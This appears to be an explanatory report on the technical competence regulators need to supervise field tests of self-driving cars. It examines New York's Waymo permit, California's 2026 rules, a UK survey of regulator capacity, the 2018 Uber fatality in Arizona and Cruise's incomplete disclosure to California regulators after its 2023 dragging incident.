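# Technical competence to supervise AI testing in the field

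## What supervising a field test involves

A field test is a trial of a new technology among people and property outside the developer's premises, before or during its early commercial use. Self-driving cars on public roads are the best-known example, but companies also test delivery drones over suburbs, hiring software on real applicants and diagnostic tools in clinics. The law usually makes a public body responsible for permitting the trial, monitoring it, investigating what goes wrong and stopping it if necessary. This body may be a transport department, an aviation agency, a consumer office or, for real-world tests of AI systems under the European Union's AI Act, a national authority. It needs technical competence, which means the ability to judge a developer's technical claims without relying on the developer's judgement.

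New York City's Department of Transportation had to supervise a field test in 2025, when Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, wanted to test in Manhattan and Brooklyn. The department's guide for applicants, *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, says that staff review a company's technology, testing plan, driver training and approach to safety, particularly as shown in earlier tests in cities. An applicant pays $5,000 a year and must already hold a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Gothamist's *New York City gives self-driving taxi firm Waymo the green light* (2025), the city issued the permit on 22 August 2025 for eight cars, each with a driver and no passengers. CBT News' *Waymo granted permit to start testing autonomous driving in NYC* reported that Waymo also had to give the city data and coordinate with the police and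 emergency services.

Waymo's New York test ended in spring 2026, when the city and state permits both expired. Waymo had reported no collisions, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. That is good news, but it is rather weak evidence of how the cars would behave alone, because a trained person sat at the wheel throughout. To judge that, a supervisor would need to know how often that person took over, and why.

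### The five tasks

Supervising a field test involves deciding whether to allow it, setting conditions, monitoring it, investigating incidents and, if need be, stopping it. New York's permit already involved most of these tasks. California's rules for self-driving cars and trucks, announced in April 2026, cover all five in much more detail and give a good idea of what each demands of the officials who carry it out.

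Deciding which vehicles to admit to testing starts with classifying them. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives or constantly supervises, and the software at most handles steering and speed together. At Level 3, an automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions) drives by itself, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over within its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer designed it. If something fails, it brings the car to a safe stop. A Level 5 system would drive on every road and in all weather that a human driver could manage. The scale describes how human and machine divide the driving, but does not measure how well the machine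 drives. It has legal consequences in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the text of its new rules, counts a vehicle as autonomous if it reaches Level 3 or its maker designed it with that goal. The department may consult demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the press to decide whether a vehicle qualifies.

The next step is to review the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. Applicants in California describe theirs under 14 headings, including the likely hazards of the intended use and the delay in the data link between a car and the remote staff who advise it. Department staff have ten business days to tell the applicant whether the file is complete, and they then review its substance. A competent reviewer identifies the claim the argument most depends on and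 examines the evidence for it. If a company argues that its car brakes for pedestrians at night because it did so in ten thousand simulated encounters, the reviewer needs to know whether the simulation included dark clothing, whether the engineers had tuned the software on those same encounters, and what went wrong in the ones where the car failed to brake.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV concedes that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems, so each company explains which standards and methods it chose. The department accepts a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the evidence itself "may be highly technical and voluminous". The reviewer therefore reads a summary written by the party with the most to gain from approval. Outside experts may help under confidentiality agreements, but the Silicon Valley business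 group SVLG complained in its letter on the revised draft that nobody had publicly defined how the state would choose them.

Admission also involves a judgement about test miles. The maker of an ordinary car must log 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it may remove the driver, and Mishra (2026), reporting for Reuters, notes that the same threshold applies again to the driverless phase before commercial service. For heavy trucks the figure is 500,000, and in the first phase up to 400,000 may come from other states if conditions there are the same or "comparable" in road type, speed, climate, signs and markings. Somebody at the department has to decide, for example, whether a dry desert interstate is comparable to California's Central Valley in winter fog.

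Even perfectly representative test miles are weaker evidence of safety than their total suggests. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a crash, the highest crash rate compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. That is about one crash per 17,000 miles after 50,000 crash-free miles, and one per 167,000 after 500,000. The calculation assumes a constant risk per mile, which does not hold if the developer keeps changing the software. If a test driver is on board, the record also reflects the combined performance of driver and system. A mileage threshold can screen out bad systems, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of death, because fatal crashes on American roads are many millions of miles apart.

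The conditions on a test should address the weaknesses found in the review. In California, applicants list the weather, traffic and roads their system cannot handle, and the official has to judge whether the list is complete and whether anyone could tell if a car broke the limits. Some limits are easy to check. For example, the state bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots or similar sites, and location records show where a truck went. A limit such as "no heavy rain" is harder to check because it requires a definition of "heavy" and a record of when the car drove in such rain. The department had also proposed that truck makers submit every route they would use, but dropped the idea after companies called it burdensome. It said it would rely instead on safety-case descriptions and regular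 operating data.

Monitoring a field test depends heavily on which events are counted. California used to collect "disengagements", meaning every occasion on which the automated system switched off or a human switched it off. The new rules replace these with failures that prevent the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV explained that disengagements mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with dangerous ones and gave little insight into safety, as the industry had also argued. This is a good argument, since the old count made a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one whose drivers waited longer to take over. But the new count requires someone to judge whether each takeover happened because the system malfunctioned or because the driver was being careful. The company makes that judgment first, and an official who cannot check it against a sample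 of the logs has to accept it.

Investigation means working backwards through those logs. After a fatal crash such as Uber's in Arizona in 2018, an investigator has to establish what the sensors registered, how the software classified the object, what it planned to do, and when a human could still have intervened. California's department can issue a notice asking for preliminary information about an incident and a fuller "request for information". Both are useful only to an official who knows what to ask for. One who asks only for the video may never learn how the software classified what the camera saw.

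A test that has to stop often has to stop before the investigation is finished. The California rules define an "imminent hazard" as a situation in which severe injury is substantially likely unless somebody restricts or halts operations before the inquiry can end. The department may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit, and to choose among these it must quickly estimate how widespread the fault is. The fault may be limited to one car with a dirty sensor or one kind of junction, or it may be in software that the whole fleet runs. Applicants must report the software version of each test car, which helps if somebody at the department can connect a fault to a version. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a power for local officials to keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

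### Permission on the applicant's word

A supervising body can avoid much of the work of admitting applicants by letting them self-certify. It then grants permission based on an applicant's signed statement that it meets the requirements, without running its own test. California reviews safety cases but also relies on certificates. The manufacturer certifies that its test drivers are competent, that its cars comply with federal safety standards and can operate without a driver at Level 4 or 5, and that emergency callers will reach its staff within 30 seconds.

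Self-certification is cheap and quick, and it makes a named signatory responsible, sometimes under penalty of perjury. It suits facts that are easy to check later, like the 30 seconds. For a claim such as "this car can drive itself safely downtown", the signature mostly shows that the company is confident. The threat of punishment deters false statements only if someone is likely to discover them, and discovering them takes the same expertise that the body did without at the start. Self-certification therefore postpones the need for technical competence until the monitoring and investigation stages, when the cars are already on the road.

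### What a supervising body can lack

To supervise a field test, a body needs technical competence and enough staff, information, legal power and independence to use it. "Capacity" here means all five together, and a body can fall short in any of them.

A shortage of expertise is easily confused with a shortage of staff, but the remedies differ. A department with twenty licensing clerks and nobody who can read a safety case has to hire engineers, train people or borrow specialists, because more clerks will not help. If it has one superb engineer and forty applications waiting, it needs more staff, which is largely a matter of budget. Money also limits expertise. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, points out that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more.

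Supervisors need information as well as expertise, since even the best engineer cannot interpret a log that the company withholds. The remedy is a duty to report, a right of access and a penalty for omissions. Von Knebel uses the term "information capture" for regulated companies overwhelming officials with complex material or showing them only a selected part of it. Overwhelming officials works best when the supervisory body is short of staff, while selective disclosure works best when it has no right to see the rest.

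Only legislatures can grant legal power. Even if New York City's transport department were convinced that Waymo's cars needed no one at the wheel, it could not allow them to run that way, because state law requires an operator in the vehicle. Independence is the freedom to reach a conclusion that the company or a political superior dislikes. Secure funding, published reasons for decisions and limits on officials' later employment in the industry all protect it. However, von Knebel observes that waiting periods before an official may join a company can deter the specialists a regulator needs, while recruiting from the industry fills the gap in expertise but raises doubts about loyalty.

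### Britain's survey of its regulators

A 2022 British study was an early attempt to find out how far a whole country's regulators fell short on AI. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, carried it out for the government's Office for AI. The researchers planned a survey tool to track the readiness of every UK regulator, but found that no single list of UK regulators existed. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they compiled their own, which ranged from the Bank of England and the Civil Aviation Authority to the Farriers Registration Council. They then piloted the tool and interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators.

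The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* reports significant gaps across the regulatory system, within organisations and among individual staff. Regulators described limited knowledge and skills, weak coordination with one another, scarce resources and difficulty attracting and keeping talent. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they most often mentioned organisational shortcomings, especially a limited ability to absorb and share new knowledge about AI, and largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. These findings are regulators' opinions of themselves, and their staff were not asked to assess a safety case. The researchers' summary of common obstacles also omits legal powers and access to companies' data, so the survey is mainly informative about expertise, staffing and organisation.

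The interviewees did not want a single AI regulator, and they thought a support unit inside government might threaten their independence. The study therefore proposed a shared hub at a politically independent institution to pool specialists, training and tools. Gilbert + Tobin considered this proposal modest compared with the problems it was meant to solve.

By 2022 the UK government's strategy was to have existing regulators govern AI where people use it, with a light touch, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that this would work only if the regulators were "properly resourced and empowered", a warning quoted in Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024). The committee's inquiry had heard that regulators did not seem to know what was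 happening with the central support teams they had been promised. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024) reports that the government committed £10 million to regulators' AI expertise within days of the warning. A further £2.7 million followed in September 2025, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025).

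Much of the later effort went into the use of AI by regulators, which the Turing researchers had distinguished from the regulation of AI. Most of the projects that DIGIT lists for the 2025 money are of this kind, such as AI-assisted analysis of accident reports and a unified platform for regulatory guidance. They may save staff time, but they do not teach an inspector to judge a developer's claims. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* is more directly useful. It lets a regulator rate itself at each stage of its work, though again without an outside check. In January 2026 ministers were still writing to 19 regulators to ask how they would enable safe AI-powered innovation (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation*, 2026), and the law firm Bird & Bird judges in *AI regulation in the UK* that some regulators still lack the resources and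 technical expertise to deal with AI meaningfully.

### Who supervises what in the United States

American supervision is split by level of government as well as by subject. Federal agencies regulate the safety of the machines, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covering road vehicles and the Federal Aviation Administration covering aircraft. States license drivers and decide who may use the roads. Cities provide police and fire services. A higher level of government may also bar a lower one from making its own rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can do this to the states, and a state legislature to its cities, either explicitly or by passing a law that conflicts with the lower government's rules. The argument for pre-emption is that manufacturers then face one set of requirements, written by a government that can gather specialists more easily. The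 drawback is that the people who see a hazard first may have no say over it.

San Francisco's dispute with California over the 2026 rules shows how hard it can be to tell which of the five things is missing. The state's draft required driverless cars to carry an indicator that firefighters and police could read from outside the vehicle. The department then removed the requirement because, it said, NHTSA has authority over vehicle equipment and design. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, replied that no law compelled the deletion, that the department had accepted the industry's arguments, and that emergency workers would face more danger. It described a fire crew that reached an overturned car and found several autonomous vehicles stopped close by. The department's explanation implies that the state lacked legal power and only the federal government could make the rule, while the city's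 implies that the state had the power but lacked the independence to use it.

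## Arizona and the 2018 Uber crash: permission without examination

Arizona had the legal power to examine self-driving cars before companies tested them on its roads, but it chose not to. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that told state agencies to support such tests. It set few requirements for developers. According to the federal Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed employee, contractor or other authorised person had to monitor and operate the car. The state's transport department could add rules, but the order did not tell it to require applications, and the department did not require any.

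When the ride-hailing company Uber moved tests to Arizona in December 2016, state officials promoted the lack of special requirements. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said there were "no special permits or licensing required". A test car needed the same registration as any other car.

The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee to advise public agencies on how best to advance testing. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* lists nine members, from the governor's office, the insurance, transport and public safety departments, and the University of Arizona. They first met a year after the order and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, met only twice. A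 member later told federal investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety, and that it saw no need to do more as long as companies obeyed the order and existing statutes. Neither the committee nor the two departments responsible for roads and policing had collected any safety information from developers, so the members had none to assess, whatever their expertise.

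On 1 March 2018 Ducey issued a second order, which Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* described as the end of an era of "unfettered" companies. It applied mainly to cars with nobody inside. Their developers had to state in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could stop safely if the system failed, and met registration, licensing and insurance requirements. The transport department had no process for checking these statements. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to file a statement.

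### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors worked. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. Hard braking from that speed would have stopped the car in about two seconds.

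The failure was in how the software interpreted the sensor data. To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for its class. It predicted, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road.

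| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
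| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who might cross away from a crosswalk, so even if it had classified her correctly, it could have predicted her path only by tracking her consistently as a pedestrian.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It had programmed a one-second pause in these cases, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her. After the pause, the car would brake if the maximum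 permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert for Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The pause probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the pause began. Without the pause, the car would still have hit her, but at a somewhat lower speed.

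The car, a Volvo XC90, came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. A manufacturer's simulation of its own product deserves some caution, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also tested the standard car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

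The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

### What an examiner could have asked

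Some of the most useful questions required no engineering knowledge. An official could have asked to see Uber's safety plan and meet the person responsible for it. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the self-driving unit had a technical system safety team but no formal safety plan or operational safety manager. The official could also have asked how Uber knew its operators were watching the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported an infraction. Those few reviews identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber knew that operators used their phones. It still cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars.

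An engineer would also have asked what the car does when a collision is imminent, and which of Volvo's safety systems Uber had switched off and what replaced them. Uber's staff could have answered straight away, because these were deliberate design decisions. The answers would have shown that if the software recognised a hazard too late, only the operator could brake hard. Combined with the answers about staffing, they would have shown that the whole test depended on one person whom nobody was checking.

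An examiner who asked about people crossing away from crosswalks would probably have found another weakness. The software did not account for jaywalkers, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them and the operators met them routinely. The loss of past positions would have been much harder to find, and a review of documents would probably have missed it. An examiner would have needed to know enough about tracking software to ask what happens when a classification changes, or to stage a night-time crossing with a bicycle and watch the output.

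Many conventional checks would have given an official good reason to approve the test. The operator had a valid licence, three weeks of training, a clean disciplinary file and a performance award. The car was mechanically sound and complied with federal standards, which did not require automatic emergency braking, so switching it off broke no rule. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. No pedestrian had been hurt on that stretch of road in ten years.

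An examiner in 2017 would have had dozens of other questions and no way of knowing which one would matter, so hindsight makes this look easier than it was. But what the car does in an emergency is an obvious question, and Uber's later changes suggest that asking it could have led to improvements. After the crash, the company changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together. It also removed the pause, had the software keep objects' past positions, and put a second person back in the car.

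Pennsylvania offers some evidence of what a review can achieve. The state had no testing guidance when Uber tested there before the crash. In July 2018 it began asking companies for plans to deal with operator fatigue and inattention, and for a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 miles per hour. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies that applied had to supply more documents or explanations before they received a permit. Reviewers therefore found gaps, but this doesn't show that they prevented crashes, and NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules worked.

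### How the Board ranked the causes

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It then cited three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The Board attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The last two contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

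State oversight therefore comes last in the ranking, and Arizona did not cause the crash. Better officials could have helped only by making Uber change its plans or by refusing permission. Arizona law already prohibited watching television while driving, so the committee was right that existing statutes covered the operator's conduct. But it overlooked that such a rule does little when the person it applies to is alone in a car at night. Research on automation had shown for decades that humans are poor at monitoring reliable machines. A test that relied on one human doing so for hours had a foreseeable weakness of the kind a review is meant to find.

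### Experts without a standard

The Board recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that a task group of experts evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. This second recommendation directly addressed technical competence, but it raised the problem of what standard the experts would use.

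In 2018 there was no accepted standard for this. NHTSA had published voluntary guidance on 12 safety areas, but it gave little detail on how to achieve the goals and no method for judging whether a company had achieved them. SAE International had issued guidelines on road tests that covered operator training and oversight but set no performance criteria. An industry standard, UL 4600, was still awaiting approval when the Board reported, and it dealt mainly with finished products. The Board acknowledged that it would be difficult to devise a standard measure of how well a system perceives its surroundings, and called instead for a "holistic assessment" of all the relevant safety areas.

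Even without a standard, experts could have seen the flaw in Uber's plan, which depended on an attentive operator but did almost nothing to keep the operator attentive. The one-second pause would have been harder to judge. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end collisions, which made up 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, so Uber had a reason to suppress false alarms. No published threshold specified how much delay was acceptable to avoid a given number of false alarms. A panel that rejected the design would have been relying on its own judgement against the company's, and Uber could reasonably have asked where the limit came from.

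The Board also wanted NHTSA to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them, which would have given states a minimum level of assessment to build on. Two days after the Board's hearing in November 2019, NHTSA's acting head, James Owens, told the Senate that setting standards too quickly risked "stymying innovation", according to FreightWaves' *Regulators waver on autonomous vehicle crash safety oversight*. In a letter the following March, NHTSA (2020) declined to require the reports. It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and promised to reconsider when there was more agreement. NHTSA was right about the lack of consensus, but its reply made its evaluation of the companies depend on their agreeing on a method. The Board had argued that a framework for supervising tests was already attainable, even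 if standards for finished cars were not.

The other two recommendations had better recorded outcomes. The Board asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and municipal officials, to tell states about the crash and encourage them to require applications and expert review. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the Board closed this recommendation in December 2020. But the association could only encourage its members, and the same page notes that many states still lack such requirements. The Board had also asked Uber's self-driving unit to complete a formal safety management system. It closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the unit.

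As of August 2026, the Board's page showed no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA or Arizona. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, when the company had already stopped them itself, but other developers could continue under the same rules. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law, by 59 votes to none in the House and 26 to one in the Senate. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, a summary of the bill, a driverless car needs a certifying statement and a plan for dealing with the police. The transport department may request information from an owner, which gives officials a way to obtain evidence once they suspect a problem, and may suspend a car's registration after notice and a hearing. The law also bars cities and counties from adding requirements, with an exception for airports. The summary mentions no expert review,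 and it lists no certifying statement for a car with a licensed person ready to take over, as in Uber's test.

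## California and Cruise: reliance on the company's account

Unlike Arizona's officials, California's had a permit system, the power to suspend permits and, by 2023, nine years of experience regulating tests. According to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for state legislators, the state began regulating tests with a driver in 2014. In 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, which means running the cars outside a test programme, for example as taxis. Until 2026, a company could move from one stage to the next without completing a set number of miles.

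Two state agencies regulate driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether a car can drive safely on public roads and approves its operating conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter transport, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. To sell driverless rides, a company needs a DMV deployment permit and a Passenger Safety Plan, which explains, for example, how riders find the right car and reach staff during a trip. If the DMV suspends the company's deployment permit, the company automatically loses the CPUC's permission too. Cities can enforce traffic law but don't control either permit. Los Angeles asked in 2023 for authority over the number and location of the cars, but the CPUC refused to delegate any.

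### The vote of August 2023

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It could already give free driverless rides across the city day and night, but it could charge only in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A refusal would not have taken its cars off the streets during the day, though it would have weakened the incentive to add more.

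The city's transport agencies objected, and CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) sets out their evidence. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 unexpected street stops by driverless cars, the large majority involving Cruise. The stops lasted from minutes to hours. The city believed that it knew of only a fraction, because most reports came late at night, when few people were about. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene. Three days before the vote, the fire chief and her colleagues presented the problem to the Commission in person (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders*). The city wanted the state to define measures of readiness and publish the results for at least 30 days before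 any expansion. It also asked the Commission to keep the service out of downtown, bar it at peak hours and let the fleet grow only in steps.

The Commission called the incidents concerning but approved the expansion, with no limit on hours, area or fleet size. Its rules required only that the Passenger Safety Plan be complete and reasonable. They set no threshold for past performance, and Commission staff ruled that the city could not use a protest to reopen the rules. The Commission also declined to reassess the car's driving, because that was the DMV's job. It had received 39 supportive responses, several from disability organisations, describing benefits such as better mobility for people with disabilities.

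San Francisco also calculated, from four crashes in about 790,000 miles, that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes far more often than human drivers. The Commission replied that this was too little data, that a safety driver had been present in three of the four crashes, and that other road users had rear-ended the Cruise car in three. It was right that the data were too limited, because a count of four is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about one to ten over the same distance. But the Commission described Cruise's record as good, citing only five collisions without injury under its driverless deployment permit. Even if all 790,000 miles had been free of injuries, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as one injury crash per 263,000 miles. The resolution's appendix also describes a June 2022 crash in driverless mode, after which people in both vehicles were treated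 for minor injuries.

The Commission dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its findings. Yet its own rules did not require companies to report unplanned stops, so the city had no better data, which helped Cruise. SFMTA had pointed out that the rules predated any driverless service on San Francisco's streets. The Commission accepted that the rules needed updating and had already started to revise the reporting requirements, but it did not make Cruise wait for the new ones.

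The CPUC voted three to one on 10 August to let Waymo and Cruise collect fares, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Cities Today reported that several Cruise cars stalled in the street the next day, and that the company blamed an overloaded mobile network near a concert. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder sanction, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

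### Twenty feet of missing footage

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market streets, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's summary of the DMV's findings. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor bump, but the system did not recognise that a person was under the car.

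By the following morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 other employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators. The company planned to play the whole video to officials, let it "speak for itself" and answer whatever they asked. Dan Luu summarised the firm's report in detailed notes.

On 3 October Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and other officials. Many attended remotely, and the video sometimes froze or skipped. InsideEVs quotes the law firm's finding that in all but one of the first meetings, connection problems prevented or may have prevented regulators from seeing the entire accident clearly. Cruise's plan also relied on officials to ask about the dragging, and those who had not seen it could hardly do so.

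The DMV was blunter in its order suspending Cruise's deployment permit. California DMV (2023) states that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shared "the full video", according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. A broken transmission might reconcile the two accounts of the video, but it does not explain why nobody from Cruise told the department that the car had dragged the woman.

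Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*), but it did find an adversarial attitude to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Cruise paid for the investigation, so the conclusion about intent deserves less weight than the admission that so many employees knew. Quinn Emanuel also left the assessment of the cars' safety to people with engineering expertise.

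On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits immediately, with "no set time" for the suspension to end (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It relied partly on a rule covering vehicles that are unsafe for public operation, and KQED quoted the DMV's complaint that Cruise had "failed to disclose" the second movement. Cruise could still test with a driver at the wheel (Hull and Welch, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, 2023).

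The DMV therefore took 22 days from crash to suspension, and for the first 11 it did not have the full video. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road throughout. More expertise could have shortened the delay. An engineer who knew that such cars often pull over after a collision might have asked on 3 October what this one did after it stopped, though Cruise would still have had to supply the answer. The department had the legal power to act and used it, but it could judge the crash only from the evidence Cruise gave it.

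The financial penalties came later and were small. Cruise offered the Commission a settlement in January 2024, and a judge ordered it to file the law firm's report along with its request for approval (Cruise (2024)). The Commission eventually approved a $112,500 penalty. IoT World Today had reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first reports under the federal crash-reporting order had omitted the dragging. In November Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in late 2024.

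### What the 2026 rules add

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV order a company to cut its fleet, shrink its territory or hours, or put a person in the car. In August 2023, the DMV could only negotiate such restrictions. A company that wants to extend its service to new areas or hours, as Cruise did, must file an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, complete another 25,000 autonomous test miles in the intended conditions.

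Approval still depends on the company's submissions. The California DMV must grant a deployment permit if the manufacturer has supplied everything required and the manufacturer's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also certifies that it is satisfied with its own test results. The process does not require the department to test a car itself.

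The DMV is in a better position after a crash than it was in 2023. Companies with deployment permits must now send it their crash reports, which the old rules required only during testing. It can demand video, plots of the car's speed and braking, and footage marked with the objects the software was tracking. It can also suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information. But the data recorder that the rules require only has to save the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's car dragged the woman after it hit her. The DMV may ask for later footage, but the recorder rule does not require the company to have kept any.

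In September 2025 an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because the law applied to human drivers (AutoSpies (2026)). Since 1 July 2026 police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The rules attach no fine to these notices, although news reports called them traffic tickets, and the Assembly Transportation Committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with them. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marked it urgent. The DMV therefore depends on the company to report its own violation. When officers issue a notice without stopping the car, they send a copy directly to the DMV, which is a better arrangement.

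Someone would have to administer stronger penalties. In *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), the Judicial Council of California opposed as unworkable a plan to send driverless cars' violations to traffic courts. SFMTA worried that the draft notice form raised too many questions for officers, and argued that citing a driverless car should be no harder than citing a person. A 2026 bill, AB 2193, would make companies responsible for their cars' traffic violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

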